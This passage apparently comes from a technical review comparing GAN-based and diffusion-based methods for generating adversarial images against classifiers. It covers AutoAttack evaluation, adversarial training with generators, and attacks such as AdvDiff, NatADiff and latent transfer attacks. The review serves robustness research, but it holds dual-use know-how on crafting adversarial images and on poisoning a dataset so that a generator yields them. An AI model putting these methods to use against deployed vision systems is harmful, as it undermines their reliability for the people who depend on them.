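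AdvGAN's lead over the other two attacks is also less informative than it looks. Xiao and colleagues set the Carlini–Wagner margin κ to zero, so that attack stops once an example barely fools the undefended network. Such an example is unlikely to fool a different network, and it may use only a fraction of the permitted change. The table doesn't include PGD, which usually uses all of the permitted change.

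### How researchers measure robustness now

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit because a better attack might have fooled the network on more images, so a weak attack can make a defence seem more robust than it is.

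Croce and Hein identified PGD's fixed step size as one of two causes of many of its failures. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and goes back to the best image so far.

The other cause is cross-entropy loss. Suppose f gives raw scores of 10, 4 and 1 to three classes, and the first is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all of the classifier's decisions unchanged, but the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale:

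$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\ne y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $Z_{\pi_1}$ and $Z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is −6/9, or −0.67, both before and after the multiplication. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.7% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.2% against Auto-PGD with a targeted version of this loss.

Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

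1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because each can miss adversarial examples that another finds. On one defence, the attack with cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.5%, while the attack with the targeted loss reduced it to zero.

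Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 defended networks without random components. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) made AutoAttack the standard test for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that had more than 120 entries when they described it. They also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, and one warning sign is a black-box attack that does better than the white-box ones. They noticed this on a defence for which AutoAttack had measured 18.5% robust accuracy. Running the black-box Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced that to 7.4%.

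None of AutoAttack's four components is a generator, and there are good reasons not to rely on one to evaluate robustness. An evaluator would have to train a new generator for each network and choose its loss weights. If the generator's training failed, the network would look robust. When Lu and colleagues reran AdvGAN on an undefended ResNet18, the network's accuracy didn't change, so an evaluator who used only AdvGAN would have judged the network perfectly robust.

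Some later attacks are learned, but they still run a search on each image. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) trains a network to choose the steps of an attack, which lowered the accuracy of defended classifiers more than the hand-designed methods it was compared with. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of attacks, using AutoAttack's components as building blocks.

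### Do fast generators help adversarial training?

Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's speed could accelerate adversarial training, which needs new examples throughout. But the classifier changes with every update, so the generator has to keep training too.

Adversarial training should minimise the loss under the most damaging perturbation for each image. Training against a generator minimises the loss under the generator's perturbations, which is only a lower bound on that worst-case loss. A classifier can bring the lower bound close to zero by learning to resist the generator's patterns, while other perturbations still fool it.

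Jiang and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10. The table compares their generators with PGD training, whose accuracy figure comes from Mądry and colleagues' original paper.

| Method of training | Seconds per epoch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator that receives the image | 294 | 94.5% | 0.01% |
| Generator that also receives the gradient | 618 | 85.8% | 51.2% |
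| The same generator, applied twice | 805 | 85.4% | 54.3% |
| PGD | 1,311 | 87.3% | 47.0% |

The first generator is the most similar to AdvGAN's, and training against it gave no protection. It also took much longer than ordinary training, which took 107 seconds per epoch. Adding the gradient made the method work, and training still took only about half as long as PGD training.

The gains over PGD training may be smaller than they look. Jiang and colleagues tested the networks with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and 100 steps of PGD already cut accuracy from 51.2% to 47.7%. They also combined their generator with adversarial interpolation training, another defence, and reported 80.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a published network that used adversarial interpolation without the generator. Its accuracy fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.5%, so the 80.9%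 is very doubtful.

Wang and Yu got better results from a generator that received only the image. Under a 10-step white-box PGD attack on CIFAR-10, their classifier kept 44.3% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for one they trained on PGD examples. They updated the generator five times for each classifier update because the classifier otherwise tended to overpower it. This may explain why they avoided Jiang and colleagues' failure. But their PGD-trained classifier had a clean accuracy of only 75.3%, which makes it a weak baseline, and 10 steps is a weak attack. On MNIST, PGD training did better, with 92.9% accuracy compared with 87.1%.

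Later designs add to the generator's training objective or limit its role. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) reports that training both networks on cross-entropy alone leads to weaker perturbations, and adds a term that rewards variety. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), a small generator receives the image and its gradient and supplies only the starting point for a fast gradient-based attack. The paper reports robustness comparable to PGD training. The method also avoids catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness late in training that affects fast methods.

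*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) uses the generator to make extra training images, while PGD still makes all the perturbations, so the generator doesn't speed up the attack. The idea is that adversarial training protects the regions around the training images but leaves much of the space around unseen images undefended, and that generated images can fill some of the gaps.

Rob-GAN raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong PGD attack from 29.6% to 36.4%. On 143 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 13.7% under the largest perturbation and from 20.1% to 32.4% on clean images. Croce and Hein found that additional training data improved on plain adversarial training, which lends some support to the idea of training on generated images. But PGD was the only attack used to test Rob-GAN, and its classifier also learned to tell real images from generated ones, which may have contributed to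 the gain.

Gradient-based adversarial training can also be made faster without a generator. Wong and colleagues replaced PGD with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues' classifier kept 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained classifier kept 44.0%. The two classifiers differ in other ways, but with such a small gap, speed alone is a weak reason to train a generator.

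## Do diffusion models do this better than GANs?

Diffusion models are probably better than GANs at generating adversarial examples that are complete synthetic images. But only one study compares the two directly, and much of diffusion's advantage in that study seems to come from a better image model rather than a better attack. Generators that need only a single pass are still much faster.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, an algorithm adds varying amounts of Gaussian noise to real images, and a network called the denoiser learns to predict that noise, with squared error as its loss. Unlike a GAN, the model trains without a competing discriminator. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over 20 to 500 steps in the attacks below. Because the image forms gradually, an attacker can push it towards a misclassification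 at every step, using a denoiser that someone else has trained.

### A guidance weight in place of α

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, attack a conditional diffusion model, whose denoiser takes the intended class y as an input. Write k for the number of steps left (t is still the target class), $x_{k-1}$ for the image after an ordinary denoising step, and $f_t$ for the probability that f gives to t. Each step then gets a correction:

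$$x'_{k-1} = x_{k-1} + w\,\sigma_k^2\,\nabla \log f_t(x_{k-1}).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the noise in that step, and w is the guidance weight.

The correction comes from Bayes' rule. An ordinary step draws $x_{k-1}$ from a Gaussian. To favour images that f assigns to t, the attacker multiplies the Gaussian's density by $f_t^w$. If $\log f_t$ is nearly linear over such a short step, the product is another Gaussian with its mean shifted by the correction above.

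If this held exactly at every step, the finished images would follow a distribution proportional to $p(x \mid y)\, f_t(x)^w$, where $p(x \mid y)$ is the diffusion model's own distribution for class y. Of all distributions q, that one minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log f_t(x)] + \frac{1}{w}\,\text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y)\big).$$

The first term is the usual misclassification loss. The second is a realism loss, weighted by 1/w instead of the α used in a GAN attack, so a higher guidance weight w puts more emphasis on fooling f. The model p stays frozen, so there is no inner optimization problem to solve. The attacker can also change w for each image without retraining, much as Carlini and Wagner search for a new c for each image.

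For the earlier classifier that gets 1% of the data wrong, again with a 0–1 loss, guidance multiplies the odds of an error by $e^w$, so the share of images that fool f is 2.7% at w = 1, 60% at w = 5 and 99.6% at w = 10. Like the ideal GAN attack, guidance only draws existing errors more often. The images should therefore keep their true label, because a real 8 has almost no probability under the model's distribution for 3s. But a large w also makes any 8s that the model draws by mistake more common.

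In practice, guidance falls short of this ideal. The classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradient on a very noisy image is not very informative, and Dai and colleagues found that guidance was ineffective in the early steps. They therefore also adjust the starting noise. After generating an image, they compute the gradient of $\log f_t$ at that image, add a multiple of it to the starting noise and run the whole process again. On ImageNet, they do this for five rounds.

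### AdvDiff beside a GAN latent search

| | GAN latent search | AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack changes | The latent vector z | The noisy image at each step, and the starting noise |
| Misclassification term | $-\log f_t(G(z,y))$ | $-\log f_t(x_{k-1})$, weighted by w |
| Source of the intended class | y, as an input to G | y, as an input to the denoiser |
| What keeps the image realistic | Frozen G and a soft limit on z | Frozen denoiser, which keeps cleaning the image after each push |
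| Path of the gradient | Through f and G | Through f, plus a decoder if the model works on compressed images |

Dai and colleagues argue that this difference favours diffusion. A GAN describes a whole image with relatively few numbers, so changing z can alter the image's content and even its class. G also never trained on latent vectors that an attack had altered. AdvDiff makes many small changes in a much larger space.

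They tested the argument by running Song and colleagues' search on two conditional GANs, SAGAN and BigGAN, to attack ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The FID column gives each image model's score before and after the attack.

| Attack | Success, ordinary classifier | Success, adversarially trained | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with SAGAN | 99.3% | 80.6% | 41.9 → 52.8 | 10.4 |
| Search with BigGAN | 96.8% | 81.5% | 19.3 → 25.4 | 11.2 |
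| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 92.4% | 12.3 → 16.2 | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 94.5% | 12.3 → 22.8 | 9.6 |

AdvDiff has the best final FID, but most of its lead over BigGAN existed before the attack, which raised FID by about a third for both. Dai and colleagues also point to the Inception Score, which fell by 48% for BigGAN and 11% for AdvDiff. But that score depends on an Inception network's confidence, and BigGAN's images fooled Inception-v3 more than twice as often as AdvDiff's, so some of BigGAN's larger drop is a side effect of better transfer.

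The GAN search beat targeted AdvDiff on transfer to three of the four classifiers in the main comparison (35.3% against 14.9% on Inception-v3, for example). Untargeted AdvDiff is a closer match to the GAN search, because Dai and colleagues describe that search as maximising the loss on the true label. It beat the GAN search on all four classifiers by 6 to 21 points, with a slightly better FID. This is the study's strongest evidence for diffusion. However, the figures contain slips. In the appendix, BigGAN has the same three success rates for two different sets of classifiers.

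The GAN and AdvDiff differ most in how often their images keep the intended label. Twenty people viewed 50 MNIST digits from each method and marked those that seemed to show a different digit from the intended one. They marked 42.5% of the GAN's images and 10.2% of AdvDiff's. But when Song and colleagues ran their own GAN search, people rejected only 11% to 15% of the images. The GAN baseline here therefore looks unusually weak, and AdvDiff's rate is close to what a well-tuned GAN search had already achieved. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and asked people different questions.

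The times are nearly equal, although Dai and colleagues elsewhere call diffusion slower than GANs. Both can be true because a GAN generates an image in one pass, but a latent search repeats that pass many times. Two other diffusion attacks in the same test took 28 and 39 seconds.

### Guidance towards two classes at once

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, noticed that guidance like AdvDiff's only slightly perturbs the image that the same model would generate without guidance. This would explain both why AdvDiff's labels are valid and why its targeted attacks transfer poorly.

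NatADiff therefore adds visible features of the target class. The denoiser runs with no prompt, with the prompt "tiger", and with a prompt naming both the target and the tiger. Let $v_y$ and $v_{\text{both}}$ be the changes that the two prompts make to its output. With the default settings, the guidance is

$$7.5\,\big[(1-\mu)\,v_y + \mu\,v_{\text{both}}\big]$$

plus the gradient from f. To make that gradient more useful, NatADiff shows f an estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy one, and averages f's scores over several altered copies, which weakens the tiny pixel patterns that fool only one network.

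The table gives the results for images made with ResNet-50's gradients, on ImageNet classes, with untargeted attacks throughout.

| Attack | Average success on eight other classifiers | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.3% | – | 0.3 |
| DiffAttack | 41.6% | 64.1 | 14.2 |
| ACA | 49.6% | 65.0 | 96.8 |
| AdvDiff-style guidance | 38.9% | 50.2 | 13.5 |
| NatADiff | 64.3% | 51.4 | 103.1 |

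NatADiff transfers best, but the success rates for the two methods that start from noise probably include many images that classifiers would not assign to the intended class even without an attack. Targeted AdvDiff-style guidance fooled the other classifiers 31% to 35% of the time, whichever of three networks supplied the gradient. Such a steady rate suggests that many of these errors come from Stable Diffusion's images rather than the attack, but the paper's table has no row for unguided images, which would test this. The FID scores are also hard to interpret. Clean photographs score 58.0, worse than the generated images, perhaps because the sets differ in size.

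The ablations show that the guidance weights play the same role as α. On 50 images per setting, increasing the weight on f's gradient from 20 to 200 raised success against ResNet-50 from 38% to 96% but worsened FID from 234 to 319. If an image fails to fool f, NatADiff raises the weight and tries again, up to five attempts in all. Increasing μ from 0 to 0.5 raised the average success rate from 52.1% to 69.5% and improved FID, but more of the images then contained both objects, or only the target. Choosing μ by automatic scores alone would therefore have favored a setting that makes the labels less reliable. Collins and colleagues chose μ = 0.2, at which 22 people saw the true class in 91% of the images, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%.

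### Guidance without gradients

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need f's gradients. It adds noise to a compressed version of a photograph, then denoises it over five steps. At each step, it tries small random changes and uses f's output probabilities to estimate which change would do most to make f misclassify the image. It can also steer the denoiser towards the class to which f gives the second-highest probability.

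The next table shows what that steering costs, averaged over 11 ImageNet classifiers and with about 720 queries per image.

| Weight on the second-choice class | Accuracy of the classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| 1.5 | 7.9% | 63.0 |
| 2.5 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

APA-GC, the best transfer attack, left accuracy at 17.7% with an FID of 72.0, and NatADiff left accuracy at 34.3%. The comparison favours Chen and colleagues because transfer attacks never query the target classifier. Steering alone is also very weak. With half the query budget, it left ResNet-50's accuracy at 85.2%, compared with 20.8% for the query-based changes alone and 14.2% for the two together.

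The latent HopSkipJump attack of Na and colleagues is the only competing attack that originated with GANs. It left accuracy at 45.2% after 7,200 queries, but Chen and colleagues ran it in a diffusion model's latent space, so the result is weak evidence about GANs. The attack also produces images right at the decision boundary, and many returned to their original class when saved with 8-bit pixels.

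### A pretrained latent space with no denoising

*Latent Transfer Attack* (March 2026) drops the diffusion steps altogether and keeps only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses an image into a latent code and decodes it again. Starting from the code of a photograph x, the attack takes 150 gradient steps on z to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_r\, H\big(f(r(\text{Dec}(z))),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \text{mean}_i \max\big(|\text{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon,\ 0\big).$$

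Dec is the decoder, and r randomly resizes and crops the image so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact image size. The second term is a soft pixel limit with ε = 16/255, similar to AdvGAN's hinge. Every ten steps, the attack blurs the change it has made to the code.

Examples made for ResNet-50 fooled eight other ImageNet classifiers 88.7% of the time, compared with 82.2% for BFA, the best pixel-space attack on those eight, and 45.9% for DiffAttack. However, the perturbations in the comparison with BFA differed in size. If every pixel stayed within 16/255 of the original, an image's peak signal-to-noise ratio would be at least 24.0 decibels, but the attack's average is 22.3, so its typical image must exceed the limit. Varying ε from 4/255 to 32/255 also hardly changed the success rate, which suggests the penalty has little effect. The changes are easy to see. In one study, eight participants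 judged 19% of the attack's images to be originals, compared with 57% for DiffAttack and 91.5% for untouched photographs.

The paper has no one-pass generator among its baselines, but Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark allows an indirect comparison. The benchmark uses the same source network, largely the same targets and the same types of defence, and DiffAttack scores almost the same in both tests.

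| Attack, made on ResNet-50 | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP, one-pass generator | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% |
| GE-AdvGAN, one-pass generator | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% |
| DiffAttack, in the benchmark | 49.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| DiffAttack, in the latent attack's own test | 49.7% | 41.9% | 41.6% |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | 89.0% | 86.5% | 70.8% |

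LTP still has the highest success rates on convolutional networks while keeping to the pixel limit. The latent attack has the highest rates on transformers and defences, though it changes the image more. GE-AdvGAN has lower rates than the latent attack in every column. DiffAttack's rates are low partly because it puts much more weight on leaving the photograph looking untouched.

### What a single pass still offers

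Some diffusion attacks need a gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, and storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. With a GAN, the gradient passes through G once. AdvDiff also avoids the long chain, but only by applying f to noisy images. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, perturb a latent code with 20 denoising steps still to go. They process two linked copies of the code so that each step can be reversed exactly, which lets them recompute the intermediate results instead of storing them. This cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes. On 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, their attack beat the best of eight rivals by only 0.8 to 1.8 points of average transfer, depending on the source network, and none of the rivals was a GAN.

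Speed is the bigger advantage of GANs. PAR-AdvGAN makes about 335 images a second, while AdvDiff-style guidance takes 13.5 seconds per image and NatADiff takes 103. At those rates, generating five million examples for adversarial training would take about four hours with PAR-AdvGAN, two years with AdvDiff-style guidance and 16 years with NatADiff. The hardware differed, but not by enough to matter here. The advantage is limited to perturbation generators and retrained GANs such as AT-GAN, since Dai and colleagues' timings show that searching a GAN's latent space doesn't share it.

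*Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) applies the retraining idea to diffusion by training a new model on images that an attack has already altered. Ordinary sampling from this model then produces adversarial images without gradients from f. Classification success fell in direct proportion to the share of altered training images, so someone who poisons part of a public dataset could turn another team's image generator into a source of adversarial examples. Sampling avoids the gradient computation but still takes many passes, because the model has to denoise each image step by step.
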